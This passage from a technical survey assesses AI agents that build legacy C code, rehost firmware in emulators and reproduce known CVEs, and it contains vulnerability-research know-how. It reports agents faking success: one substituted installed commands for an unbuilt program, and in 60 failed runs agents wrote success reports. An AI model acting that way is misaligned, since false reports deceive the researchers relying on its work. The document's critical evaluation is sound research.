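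A bug hunter can reduce the risk of the agent changing the target by having it try an older compiler or a compiler option before it edits the source, and save every edit as a patch. Somebody then has to read the patches, because a changed include path is usually harmless, but a changed buffer size or type in the code under study may make the target a different program.

### What embedded code adds

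Embedded code usually has to run on a different kind of processor from the one in the researcher's computer. The agent can build it with a cross-compiler, which runs on one kind of processor and produces programs for another. The libraries also have to match the device's processor, so the agent can't simply install the ones made for the researcher's computer.

Grabowski found that models built curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, in 96% of single attempts with standard settings, but in only 2% when the task was a static build for ARM64 processors. Only Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at the ARM64 task, using 36 commands to download the source of four libraries, compile each for ARM64 and combine them with curl. The task required both compiling for a different processor and static linking, so the 2% doesn't measure cross-compiling alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, produced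 a valid ARM64 program but failed the task because the program wasn't static.

Code for a small device often needs a toolkit from the chip's manufacturer as well. The toolkit contains drivers, a description of the chip's memory, and headers that name fixed hardware addresses. Writing a value to one of those addresses might turn on a radio or start a timer. If the agent picks the header for a similar chip, the code may compile without errors and then use the wrong addresses when it runs.

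Some projects compile only with commercial tools, such as the compilers from IAR or Keil, which add their own keywords to C. An agent may be able to work out the installation, but a person has to buy the license and accept its terms. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit in *RAT*, where the setup agent can't handle projects that need credentials from a person. An agent could instead delete the special keywords and use GCC, but the resulting program may arrange its memory differently from the one in the device, which can change whether an overflow does any harm.

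RepoLaunch succeeded on 22 of 25 embedded software projects, but all 25 are based on Linux, and only eight are labeled as C or C++. Many are ordinary applications that people run on small computers, such as Home Assistant, which controls smart homes, and AdGuard Home, which blocks advertisements. Some are lower-level code, such as the Raspberry Pi's Linux kernel and OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. The projects don't test whether agents can handle a compiler that needs a license or a small chip without an operating system.

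Researchers can avoid much of this by compiling only the part of the code that doesn't depend on hardware. To test a camera's parser for network messages, for example, the agent copies the parser's source files into a new project and tries to compile them for a desktop computer. The errors show which hardware functions the parser uses. The agent replaces each one with a stub, a short stand-in that might return a fixed time or read from ordinary memory instead of the camera's storage. The researcher can then fuzz the parser at desktop speed with AddressSanitizer, which needs far more memory than most small chips have.

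This approach misses bugs in the drivers and in hardware timing. It can also produce crashes that no attacker could cause. For example, the camera's radio chip may never deliver a message longer than 256 bytes, but if the stub passes on messages of any length, the parser may crash on a longer one. Results can also differ between processors. A plain `char` in C can usually hold negative numbers on a desktop PC but not on most ARM systems, so the same comparison can give different answers. The researcher therefore has to confirm any bug on the device or in its firmware, and getting firmware to run without the device is a separate problem.

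### What the benchmarks measured

In an early result, ExecutionAgent (Islem Bouzenia and Michael Pradel, 2025) correctly set up 33 of 50 projects, according to *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026). Later benchmarks define success in different ways. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, also has the agent write a test for a known bug.

| Benchmark | What it covers | What counts as success | Best result |
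|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 50 projects in Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript | The project builds and its tests run | 66% |
| Build-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 148 projects in C and C++ | Every program on an expert's list exists | 67.6% |
| CompileBench (Grabowski) | 15 tasks with projects such as curl and Coreutils | The program passes checks written for the task | 100% in three attempts |
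| Multi-Docker-Eval (Fu and colleagues) | 334 tasks in nine languages, including C and C++ | The agent's test fails before a known fix and passes after it | 37.7% |
| *MEnvAgent* | 1,000 tasks in ten languages, including C and C++ | The project's test fails before a known fix and passes after it | 41.1% |
| RepoLaunch (Li and colleagues) | 997 tasks in C and C++, plus other languages | Most of the project's tests pass | 82.4% for C and C++ |
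| RAT (Huang and colleagues) | 2,500 projects in Python, Java, Rust, JavaScript/TypeScript and Go | Share of tests that pass for Python; mostly a finished build for the rest | 86.8% for Python |
| SetupX (Zhou and colleagues) | 100 projects in Python | Separate model-based reviewers confirm no setup fault | 92% |
| DeployBench (Wang and colleagues) | 51 tasks from 49 research projects in 11 languages | A hidden script runs an experiment from the paper | 51.0% |

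The score on Multi-Docker-Eval is low partly because the agent must also write a test. On average, 36% of attempts failed because the agent couldn't produce a working container, and most of the other failures involved the test script. An older version of RepoLaunch averaged 8.9% on this benchmark across several models, while Li and colleagues report roughly 80% for the current version on their own tasks. The two studies also used different models and defined success differently.

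The results on C and C++ are the most relevant to bug hunters, and they depend heavily on how popular the projects are. Li and colleagues used only projects with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Most of the projects in Build-Bench have between 50 and 500 stars. An agent called CompileAgent had built 89% of a set of famous projects, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it on less popular ones, it built about 50%. The neglected software that Ptacek wants to open up is probably more like the less popular projects.

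Even Build-Bench leaves out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues had human experts try to build 385 randomly chosen projects, then discarded 237 of them, some because the code was for another operating system or there was nothing to build, others because files were missing or the experts couldn't fix the errors. The 67.6% success rate therefore covers only projects that a person had already built. Researchers who pick obscure projects without checking them first should expect a lower rate.

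In 61.2% of RepoLaunch's failures on C and C++, a command ran out of time or memory, which had little to do with the model's skill. Li and colleagues limited each command to 30 minutes and think more time and computing power would solve most of these cases. Only about 11% of the failures happened because the agent didn't know how to install a dependency or compile the code. Each C or C++ task cost $2.68 on average, more than in any other language, but still very little compared with the cost of a researcher's time.

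DeployBench has the clearest comparison by age. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on four of ten tasks with projects released between 2011 and 2018, and on 53.7% of tasks with newer ones. One more success on the older tasks would have removed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues prohibited Docker, so agents had to make old code work on Ubuntu 22.04 instead of starting from an older system in a container, which is often the easiest solution. However, Ubuntu 22.04's standard compiler, GCC 11, only warns about undeclared functions. Build-Bench also uses Ubuntu 22.04, so neither benchmark shows how agents cope with GCC 14's stricter rules.

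Agents can probably do better now than most of these scores suggest. On the set of 152 tasks, RepoLaunch's success rate rose from 78.9% with GPT-5 to 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5, and companies have released stronger models since. Huang and colleagues also compared RAT with experienced engineers. The engineers' setups passed 89.4% of the tests after about 14 minutes, and RAT's passed 91.5% after 31 minutes. This comparison used three Python projects, so it is weak evidence about old C code.

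### Builds that pass and are still wrong

A common test of a build is whether it produced a program file. By that standard, the best agent in Build-Bench completed 85.2% of the projects, nearly 18 percentage points more than when its builds were checked against the experts' lists. A failed build can pass this test because a build that stops halfway can leave intermediate programs behind, and a bundled library may compile even though the project itself does not.

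An agent can also provide working programs without building them. When GPT-5-mini struggled to build the 2003 version of Coreutils, it created links to the commands already installed on the computer. The links had all the expected names, and the commands ran. Grabowski's checks detected the substitution, but a bug hunter who didn't notice it would be testing a modern version of the software.

Zhou and colleagues found that success rates measured by several setup tools' own criteria were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those from a separate review. In one case, 90% of projects passed a check that reads the code for missing packages without running it, but only 38% passed when the reviewers worked inside the container. The reviewers were language models and part of the SetupX system, so their verdicts could be wrong too. DeployBench, which uses hidden scripts instead of language models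 to judge success, showed a similar problem. Of 181 failed attempts, 99 showed no general error such as a crash or a missing dependency and failed only when the script tested the paper's own experiment. In 60 of the failures, the agent had stopped by itself and written a report of success.

The agents often tested the wrong thing. In one DeployBench task, GPT-5.3-Codex set up a paper's method for training language models and tested it successfully on a toy model. But the paper's experiment needed another software package, which the agent had never installed.

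A passing build may also be unsuitable for vulnerability research. Many configuration scripts leave out a feature when they can't find the library it needs. If the vulnerable code belongs to that feature, the target compiles and passes its remaining tests without containing the bug. Build-Bench's strict check wouldn't detect this if the file names stayed the same. RepoLaunch might not either, because it accepts a build when most tests pass. A program may also load the system's copy of a library instead of the old one the agent built, or be compiled without AddressSanitizer in the file that contains the vulnerable code.

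### A test on bug hunters' targets

To find out whether agents can build the targets that vulnerability researchers need, testers could collect old releases of C and C++ programs with known memory bugs, along with files that trigger those bugs. ARVO could supply some of these if the testers withheld its build instructions. The testers would ask current models to build a particular version of each program on any base system they chose. They would hide the triggering files from the agents, since an agent that knew how the program should crash could adjust the build until it crashed that way.

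A hidden script would then repeat each build on a clean computer, with and without AddressSanitizer. It would check the program and library versions and confirm that the sanitizer covered the vulnerable code. When given the file, the old release should produce the expected sanitizer report, and a fixed release built the same way should not. A person would read any changes to the source, because an agent's edit could cause the expected crash through something other than the original vulnerability.

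The test would also need embedded projects for several processors, including some that run without an operating system. Testers should report results separately for projects whose compilers are free to download, require registration or need a paid license. For projects that need a paid license, testers could install the compiler in advance and record how long that took. This would show whether agents fail because they can't use the manufacturer's tools or because nobody has given them access.

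## Whether firmware can run without its device

Makers of routers and cameras often publish update files instead of source code, so a researcher may have only compiled programs. Running those programs on an ordinary computer instead of the device is called rehosting. Agents can now get the web pages of many Linux-based devices to load in an emulator. There is much less evidence that the emulated devices behave like the real ones, and devices too small to run Linux are still hard to emulate.

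### From an update file to a web page

In *FIRMCURE*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed rehosting failures in more than 100 firmware images, then built FirmCure, a group of agents that repairs such failures. Their cases show what can go wrong at each stage of rehosting.

The researcher first unpacks the update file with a tool such as Binwalk, which scans it for byte patterns that mark known file types and extracts the device's file system, where its programs and startup scripts are stored. On D-Link's DGL-5500 router, the unpacked file system contained broken symbolic links (files that only point to other files), and the emulated system couldn't load it. Removing the dead links and restoring the missing libraries fixes this.

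Next, the researcher identifies the processor. Each program's header gives the processor's general type, usually ARM or MIPS, but sometimes the exact model matters. WAVLINK's NU516U1 crashed as soon as it started because QEMU, the emulator that most of these tools use, was emulating the wrong MIPS processor. Adding `-cpu 74Kf` to the QEMU command fixed the crash.

QEMU then has to boot a kernel, the core of the operating system. The device's own kernel depends on the device's chips, so rehosting tools usually replace it with a prepared kernel of a similar version. For Tenda's AX1806 router, the first replacement was too old for the router's programs, and FirmCure had to choose another.

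Once the kernel is running, startup scripts configure the hardware and launch background programs. On TRENDnet's TEW-813DRU, the main script waited for hardware settings that never arrived. A small made-up configuration file let the script continue.

Programs also need the device's saved settings. Many devices keep these in NVRAM, memory that retains named values, such as the network address, when the power is off. An update file doesn't include any particular device's NVRAM contents. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) listed missing NVRAM as a very common cause of failure and warned that invented values can cause false alerts or break the emulation. FirmCure had a similar problem with D-Link's DAP-1522, which lacked a configuration file, so an agent had to work out from the device's programs what the file should contain.

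The emulated device also needs network interfaces with the names and addresses its programs expect. Tenda's AC500 failed its own network check until FirmCure created `br0`, a virtual switch that joins network interfaces.

Finally, the service the researcher wants to test has to start. This is often the web server behind the administration page. On TP-Link's TL-IPC43AN camera, a program keeps checking for a file named `/tmp/jffs2_ready`. JFFS2 is a file system for flash memory, so on a real camera another program probably creates this file when the storage is ready. Nothing creates it in the emulator, so the firmware waits forever. Creating an empty file with that name is enough to get past this check.

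Most of these repairs take a few seconds once somebody knows what is wrong, but finding the cause takes much longer, and the next device will probably fail for a different reason.

### Fixed rules before agents

Firmadyne, a rehosting tool from 2016, tried to imitate missing hardware such as NVRAM, but it got web services running on only 16.3% of 1,124 router and camera images. In *Enabling the Large-Scale Emulation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied these failures and turned workarounds for them into rules. Their tool, FirmAE, applies the rules automatically and succeeded on 79.4% of the same images.

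FirmAE searches the original kernel for text such as `init=/etc/preinit` to find the first program the kernel should run. It also searches the firmware's programs for path names and creates any missing files and directories. It sets up a default network interface if none appears, and starts the web server if it hasn't started by the end of startup.

FirmAE handles saved settings by running the firmware twice. During the first run, which will probably fail, it records the names of the settings the programs try to read. For the second run, it searches the firmware's files for those names and uses the values it finds. If it can't find a value, it returns an empty string.

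Kim and colleagues explain the idea with a router's status lights. The startup process may crash because it can't switch on the lights, before it sets up the network. Nobody needs the lights to test the web interface, so FirmAE sets up the network anyway. They acknowledge that the result isn't identical to the device.

Rules like these work best on faults that somebody has already seen. FirmAE succeeded on 91.8% of the 526 older router images that Kim and colleagues used to develop the rules, but on 69.1% of 553 newer ones and 60% of camera images (27 of 45).

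### FirmCure's agents

FirmCure works in three phases. In the first, an agent reads the unpacked file system and traces which script starts which program. The agent separates programs that the web server needs from those that only control hardware, such as wireless drivers. The agent then writes a shorter startup script and keeps a list of what it left out, so that a later agent can restore a program if something needs it.

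In the second phase, an agent boots the firmware in QEMU and reads the console messages. If the boot fails, it makes one change at a time, as in an ordinary build, and retries up to five times.

The third phase begins when the system is running but the web service isn't working properly. A manager agent watches for faults and passes each one to a specialist in crashes, files or web pages, or to a general agent with access to every tool if none of those fits. The manager can't itself change the system, so a wrong diagnosis at this stage does no damage.

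The DGL-5500 shows why this can take several rounds. After FirmCure restored a missing library, the router booted, but the web server's configuration file was an empty link. An agent rebuilt the file from a template in the firmware. The new configuration required IPv6, which the emulated machine didn't support, and allowed more open files than the machine could handle. An agent changed both settings, and the web service worked.

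Hong and colleagues tested FirmCure on 21 images, with a 45-minute limit for each. All 21 opened a port for web traffic, and 19 handled requests such as logging in or reading a setting. Two images handled such requests under FirmAE, two under Greenhouse and four under Firmwell. Greenhouse and Firmwell run a device's programs without emulating the whole machine.

Six of the images needed only the shorter startup script. Of the 26 repairs in the third phase, 18 addressed file problems, such as a missing directory or a wrong path.

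The two failures were on Xiaomi's AX9000 and Netgear's XR500. The AX9000's web server crashed while handling requests, and the cause involved several of Xiaomi's own background programs that depend on each other. On the XR500, the program that carries messages between other programs never started, so the web port was open but returned no content. In both cases, the agents spent most of their time on plausible repairs that didn't help.

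Hong and colleagues measured FirmCure in detail on six images, using the model GLM-5.1. Each image cost $1.18 to $3.74, or $2.18 on average, and took 13 to 27 minutes.

The 90.5% doesn't measure how often FirmCure would work on a device that a researcher happened to choose. Hong and colleagues deliberately picked a varied set, covering 10 vendors and five processor types, and with only 21 images, each one accounts for almost five percentage points. FirmAE's very low score suggests that the set contains an unusual number of devices that older tools can't handle. Hong and colleagues also use the failures of six of the 21 devices to explain why FirmCure is needed, so they may have known some of the solutions when they wrote the repair guides that the agents consult.

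### FirmPilot's restricted edits

*FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tested agents on far more firmware. It used all 10,033 images in LFwC, a public collection of Linux firmware, that could still be downloaded.

FirmPilot restricts what its agents can change. One agent searches the web and GitHub for information about the device, and another decides which problem to work on next. Three more propose changes to startup files, saved settings and the network, and they must submit each change in a fixed format. To add a saved setting, for example, the agent gives the setting's name and value, the source of the value and a condition for using it. Ordinary software checks the proposal and applies it, then restarts the firmware and repeats the network tests. FirmPilot accepts the change only if the new run supports it.

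| Test set | Images | What counts as success | FirmAE | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirmCure's sample | 21 | The web service handles logins, settings and similar requests | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| LFwC | 10,033 | The web service returns a readable response | 25.49% | 52.39% (FirmPilot) |
| FirmAE's own benchmark | 1,122 | The web service returns a readable response | 79.4% | 82.2% (FirmPilot) |

FirmPilot roughly doubled FirmAE's success rate on LFwC but was less than three percentage points ahead on FirmAE's own benchmark. Fixed rules already handle most of that benchmark, so agents can add little. The difference was largest for vendors whose devices the rules don't fit. FirmAE reached a web service on 13 of 1,394 Ubiquiti images, and FirmPilot reached one on 396. FirmPilot still succeeded on only 13% of images from AVM, a German router maker.

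Shen and colleagues also replaced each agent in turn with a fixed rule and counted how many of the 5,256 successes were lost. Replacing the planning agent lost 2,472, replacing the agent for saved settings lost 2,003, and replacing any of the other three lost between 1,525 and 1,568. The planning agent probably matters most because the repairs depend on each other. For example, a web server may not start until it has the right settings, and fixing its network address before then is pointless.

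These counts probably overstate each agent's effect. They include images that stopped working after the replacement but not those that started working. Language models also vary from run to run, so a second run of the complete system might also have failed on some of these images.

For an ASUS DSL-N10 modem router, the settings agent filled in 198 values that the device's programs had tried to read, and the web server then started. With FirmAE's default settings, the server was unreachable.

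FirmPilot failed on 4,777 images. Of these, 2,604 failed while the firmware was running, 1,675 failed during unpacking or registration, and 498 had processors that FirmPilot couldn't handle. The agents weren't allowed to add new ways of unpacking files, so they could do little about many of these failures. Without the 1,675 unpacking and registration failures, the success rate rises to about 63%.

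All nine vendors in LFwC sell routers or other network equipment, so these results are relevant to the routers Ptacek hopes to open up to research, but they provide no evidence about printers.

### A general agent with 40 minutes

Shen and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on the same images. They gave it the unpacked firmware, basic rehosting tools and the output of earlier runs, but not FirmPilot's specialized agents or fixed formats. It reached a web service on 545 images, or 5.43%. It used an average of 3.61 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per image, compared with FirmPilot's 12,400.

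The comparison provides less evidence about Claude than readers might assume from the name Claude Code. Shen and colleagues say that all agents in their evaluation used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a light and inexpensive model, so Claude Code appears to have supplied only the software around that model. Each image also had a limit of 40 minutes, including the time QEMU needed to boot the firmware and run the tests.

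Claude Code did much worse than FirmAE, which doesn't use a language model, probably because it had a worse starting point. FirmPilot's agents begin with a system that can already run and has FirmAE's defaults to fall back on, whereas Claude Code had to assemble more of the system itself. An agent that ran FirmAE first and then worked on the failures should start at around 25%.

The experiment shows that FirmPilot's structure helps a light model a great deal when time is short. Anyone rehosting thousands of images should probably use something like it, if only because it uses fewer tokens. But a researcher studying one router can give a much stronger model a whole day, and Shen and colleagues didn't test that.

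Some signs suggest that freer agents could do better. Claude Code reached 231 images that FirmPilot didn't, so FirmPilot's restrictions may sometimes rule out the repair a device needs. FirmCure gives its agents much more freedom, including a debugger and tools for reading machine code. On the six images with detailed usage figures, its agents read about 1.5 million tokens each, more than 100 times FirmPilot's average. More time doesn't always help, though, as the XR500 still didn't work when Hong and colleagues returned to it in follow-up experiments.

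*How I Found 3 Router 0-Days* describes how this looks for one person with one target.

The account, a blog post from March 2026, covers a TP-Link router in which the author found three vulnerabilities. An AI model compared failed attempts to start the firmware in emulation, suggested what was blocking the next one, and wrote stand-ins for programs that needed the router's hardware. The author says problems that normally take days were solved much faster, but gives no measurements. The author still had to judge whether a failure was a real vulnerability or a side effect of the emulation.

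### When the web page loads but the copy is wrong

FirmPilot counts a web service as reachable if it returns any response the test can read, including a redirect or a login prompt. A web server can send a login page from a file without reading any settings or contacting another program. Bug hunters are usually more interested in the code that runs later, when the device checks a password or saves a new configuration.

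FirmCure's test is stricter because the service has to handle requests of that kind. Hong and colleagues also triggered ten known vulnerabilities on the emulated devices, which is good evidence that the code involved was working. They also found five new vulnerabilities, all in Totolink's N150RT router. That was one of the two devices that FirmAE could also run, so these discoveries don't show that agents made a new target available for research.

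Shen and colleagues ran public exploit checks against FirmPilot's emulated devices and confirmed 193 findings by hand. Of these, 163 were exposed logins, such as default passwords, and 30 were known vulnerabilities. A default password that works in the emulator may not work on a device whose owner has changed it. The password could also come from settings that an agent filled in.

Some repairs can create bugs. The web server on Tenda's AC15 router tries to connect to another program at startup and stops if it can't. In the emulator, the other program exits early because the router's hardware is missing. FirmCure uses a debugger to pause the web server just after the connection check, change the result to success, and let the server continue. The file on disk stays the same, but the web server is running without a program it normally relies on.

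Like the stubs in a desktop build of embedded code, this repair can lead to crashes that no attacker could cause on the real device, for example if the missing program normally rejects names that are too long for the web server's buffer. It can also hide bugs, because testing without the missing program won't reveal flaws in that program.

FirmAE's empty strings can also hide bugs. When a setting doesn't exist, some programs receive a null pointer and crash when they try to copy text from it. FirmAE prevents this by returning an empty string instead. If the real device also returns a null pointer, the crash is a real bug that won't appear in emulation.

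Saved settings can also decide which parts of a device an attacker can reach. In its successful runs, FirmPilot filled in 30,995 entries that affect which services are exposed and 11,781 that affect logins and access. Many values come from default files and other evidence in the firmware, but the model supplies some that this evidence doesn't determine. If one of the model's values turns on a service that the manufacturer leaves off, a researcher may find a real flaw in code that attackers can't reach on an ordinary device.

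Replacing the kernel makes some bugs impossible to study. Hong and colleagues say that FirmCure can't be used for vulnerabilities that depend on the original kernel or on special hardware, such as an encryption chip.

For these reasons, a crash in an emulator is only a lead. Shen and colleagues sent malformed requests to FirmPilot's emulated devices and recorded what they call "crash candidates" on 1,565 of them. The emulation itself may have caused some of these candidates.

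A record of every repair makes such crashes easier to check. *How I Found 3 Router 0-Days* describes keeping two copies of the TP-Link file system, one untouched and one with the repairs. If a crash involves a file that differs between the two, the researcher should suspect the repair first. Comparing the copies wouldn't reveal a change made in memory with a debugger, so the researcher also needs to save the debugger commands.

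### Chips without an operating system

Many smaller devices use a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a processor, memory and peripherals, which are hardware units such as timers and serial ports. The firmware is usually one program, with no separate kernel to replace and no startup scripts to shorten.

The program controls each peripheral through registers at fixed addresses. One register might show whether a byte has arrived on the serial port, and another might hold the byte. A peripheral can also send an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause to handle an event. An emulator therefore has to return a sensible value each time the program reads a register, and send interrupts at the right moments. There are more than 2,790 peripherals for microcontrollers with ARM Cortex processors alone, so people can't write an emulator for each one by hand.

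*FlexEmu* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the peripherals. People first write a template for each kind of peripheral, such as a timer. The timer template adds one to a counter at regular intervals and sets a flag when the counter reaches a limit. It leaves blank which registers hold the counter, the limit and the flag. The model fills in the blanks by reading the manufacturer's driver code, the source code that controls the hardware. For one family of chips, it finds the counter in a register named `CNT` and the limit in `ARR`.

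FlexEmu then uses ordinary software to check the model's answers for contradictions, such as two registers at the same address or a reference to a register that the model didn't list earlier. If it finds one, it discards the answer and queries the model again. The model has a narrower job here than in FirmCure, because it describes the hardware in advance and doesn't repair the firmware while it runs.

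Lei and colleagues ran 66 small tests on three emulated chips and compared the record of executed code with a record from the physical chip. This comparison with real hardware makes their evidence on faithfulness better than the evidence for FirmCure or FirmPilot. FlexEmu passed 65 of the tests. In the other test, the model had left out one effect of writing to a register in the analog-to-digital converter, so the driver kept waiting for a bit that never changed and the program hung. Adding one line of code fixed it.

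FlexEmu also ran 42 of 44 larger firmware samples without manual repairs. It got these results with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is old and fairly weak by current standards, so the model's ability may no longer be the main limit. A researcher still has to know which chip the device uses and have source code for its drivers. Somebody also has to choose the driver files and write a template for any new kind of peripheral. These templates averaged about 360 lines of code.

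Researchers who study commercial devices often don't have that information. For *SoK*, a survey that also reran existing tools, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 4,571 real firmware images for ARM Cortex-M, a common microcontroller family. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 of them, or 34.5%. After an hour of fuzzing, the tools had run only about 10% of the code on average.

Most of the crashes were false. Li and colleagues randomly sampled 100 crashes from runs that had covered at least 10% of the code. An automatic tool suggested a cause for 98 of them, and the researchers checked those by hand and found that inaccurate emulation had caused them all.

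In one case, the firmware stores each byte that arrives on a serial port and stops when the byte count equals the message length. On the real chip, the length is set before the program starts counting. The emulator sent the interrupt for a new byte while the length was still zero. The count had already passed zero, so it never matched the length, and the program kept writing past the end of its buffer. This looks like a serious vulnerability, but Li and colleagues concluded that the emulator had put the program in a state that couldn't occur on the hardware.

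The tools in this test don't use language models to describe peripherals. Li and colleagues left out FlexEmu because it needs driver code, so we can't compare its 65 out of 66 with their 34.5%. An agent might be able to identify a chip from text in the firmware and find the right drivers online, which would let FlexEmu work on more of these images. FlexEmu would still fail on chips whose drivers aren't public.

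Better emulation does seem to help find bugs when the drivers are available. Lei and colleagues used FlexEmu to fuzz the Bluetooth code in three open-source operating systems for small devices and found ten new bugs. Fuzzware and Hoedur, two of the tools that Li and colleagues tested, found none of the ten in five 24-hour runs. They also often reported false crashes, partly because they sent interrupts that the program had switched off to protect data it was changing. These interrupts corrupted the data.

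### Comparing copies with real devices

For Linux devices, the main measures of success come from inside the emulator. Testers could learn much more by buying a set of routers, cameras and printers and comparing each one with its emulated copy. They would record the running programs, saved settings and open services on both, along with the replies to a standard series of requests, including some that need a login or change a setting. Agents would receive only the matching update files to build the copies.

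If an input crashes the emulated copy, testers should also run it on the real device to see whether the crash is genuine. They should also take inputs that crash the real device and run them on the copy to see how many bugs the emulation hides. The real device may fail without any visible sign, so they would need a debugging connection to its processor or at least a way to detect restarts.

If the testers record the agents' repairs, they can learn which kinds do the most damage. Creating a missing directory is probably harmless in most cases, while skipping a hardware check may often cause false crashes. They could also see whether FirmPilot's restrictions produce more faithful copies than FirmCure's freer approach, or only cheaper ones.

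For microcontrollers, the testers could repeat Lei and colleagues' comparison of executed code, using commercial firmware instead of small tests. This would be harder because manufacturers often lock the connection needed to record what the chip is doing.

The results would affect when a researcher has to buy the device. If most crashes in the emulator also happen on the hardware, the researcher can look for bugs in the emulator and buy one device at the end to confirm them. Otherwise, the researcher will need the device from the start, and an agent that needs only half an hour to get the web page to load will have saved much less work.

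## Whether a reported crash has really been reproduced

Current agents can trigger most known memory bugs when given a finished build of the target. They have done worse in tests where they had to set up the target themselves, although most of those tests used models from 2025. It is harder to say how often agents report success on a bug they haven't reproduced, because researchers have tested them almost entirely on real bugs.

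### From a report to a verified failure

An agent starts by reading the report for the affected versions, the type of flaw, the function where it occurs and any hints about how to trigger it. The report on CVE-2025-65018, the libpng overflow, gives most of this.

The agent then chooses a version. The newest affected release, 1.6.50 in this case, is usually the best choice because it is easier to build on a modern system and differs least from the fixed release. The agent rebuilds the environment for that version, with AddressSanitizer if the report describes a memory bug.

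If the report includes a proof of concept, the agent tries that first. Otherwise it must derive a trigger from the description and the source code. A patch helps a lot, because it shows which check the developers added. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on known vulnerabilities, describes an agent deriving a trigger from a description of a bug in the image program GraphicsMagick. The description named a function that failed to check the length of one part of a file. The agent found the function, looked at a sample image that came with the project, and made a small test file, but the program didn't crash. The agent changed the file and tried again, and AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a heap buffer.

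The last step is to verify that the failure comes from the reported bug. On a strict test, an agent has reproduced a memory bug only if its input makes the vulnerable version fail, doesn't affect the patched version in the same way, and causes the reported type of error in the reported part of the code. Both versions need the same build settings and harness, because a difference in either could also explain why only one version fails.

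### A crash with a different cause

Suppose an agent is trying to reproduce the libpng overflow. It writes a harness that asks libpng for four bytes per pixel, three for color and one for transparency, but allocates only three. When libpng fills in the image, it writes past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow on a write in `png_combine_row`. The error type and function both match the original bug report, so the agent claims to have reproduced the bug.

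The mistake is in the harness. libpng wrote exactly as much data as the harness requested. If the agent runs the same harness and image with libpng 1.6.54, which has the fix, the program still crashes. An ordinary 8-bit image would also crash it, even though the reported bug needs a 16-bit one.

Testing against the patched version doesn't catch every mistake. The notice announcing this bug listed three other memory bugs in libpng, which the next release also fixed. An image that triggers one of them could crash 1.6.50 but not the newer release, and then only the details in the sanitizer's message would show that the agent had found a different bug. Testers can reduce this risk by using builds from immediately before and after the fix, instead of two releases that may differ in many ways.

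A strict test can also reject a correct reproduction. For example, libpng 1.6.51 fixes the overflow but contains the faulty read, so a harness with unusual row spacing could crash both versions. A script that only counts crashes would not detect that the two sanitizer messages differ. The sanitizer may also report the same overflow in a different function if the compiler has merged functions, so a mismatch in location is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a different bug.

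Agents produce many crashes like these. In the CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that still crashed the target after the developers had patched the bug. In 18 cases, these inputs showed that the patch was incomplete. Another 35 inputs also crashed the latest version of the software, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. A maintainer checking a report would have to discard a crash from an unrelated bug, though it might be useful to someone looking for new bugs.

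### Reproducing a vulnerability from its CVE number

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Genie*, built a system that tries to reproduce a vulnerability from only its CVE number. Ordinary software downloads the newest affected version and collects the description, the patch and any security advisories. One agent summarizes this material. Another reads the project's files and plans the setup without running any commands, and a third carries out the plan. An exploit agent then triggers the vulnerability, and a verification agent writes a program to check that the exploit worked.

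Three more language models act as critics of the setup, the exploit and the checking program, and they can send the work back. Ullah and colleagues designed the setup critic around mistakes they had seen models make. Some models built a simplified imitation of a project when it wouldn't install, installed the newest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or assumed without checking that a server had started.

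The checking program contains a flag, a string that it prints only if it detects the effect described in the CVE. In one CVE, the Python library sqlparse can call itself so many times that Python stops it with a `RecursionError`. The agent's first checking program accepted any output that contained this word, so an exploit could have passed by printing it. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a stricter program, which checked that the installed version was older than 0.5.0, the first fixed release, and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

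Many vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. In the web application lunary, for example, anyone could delete a dataset without logging in. The checking program for this flaw adds a dataset to the database, runs the exploit, and checks whether the dataset is gone. An exploit script that deleted the dataset directly from the database would pass this check without using the flaw. The critic that reads the script should catch this, but a run on the patched version would be more reliable, because that script would delete the dataset there too. The procedure that Ullah and colleagues describe doesn't include such a run.

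CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. It made up to three attempts at each, with a limit of $5 and 45 minutes. For 46% of the successes, no proof of concept was available beforehand.

Ullah and colleagues then examined 50 successes and 50 failures by hand. All 50 successes were correct, which is good evidence, but if 6% of all reported successes were wrong, about one in 20 samples of 50 would still contain no errors. Among the 50 failures, they found 12 correct exploits that CVE-Genie had rejected because the agents' logs didn't contain enough proof. If the same share of all 413 failures were correct exploits, the agents would have triggered about 63% of the vulnerabilities.

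#### Which software failed

An earlier version of Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues' *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) reports that the system did much better on some kinds of software than on others.

| Type of software | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 163 of 224 (73%) |
| AI platforms | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Security tools | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Command-line tools | 18 of 37 (49%) |
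| Operating systems and language runtimes | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Web applications | 171 of 383 (45%) |
| Embedded and networking software | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Cloud software | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| Mobile applications | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Desktop applications | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| Blockchain and financial software | 1 of 13 (8%) |

Libraries are easy to set up partly because a package manager can often install the exact old version with one command. Web applications need more work and better instructions. CVE-Genie couldn't build any vulnerable version of the forum software Discourse because its README only links to installation guides on another site, which the agents couldn't open. For large compiled programs, another build attempt could take 10 to 15 of the 45 minutes available. The system couldn't reproduce seven vulnerabilities on its Linux machine because they required Windows, macOS or Microsoft's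 web server.

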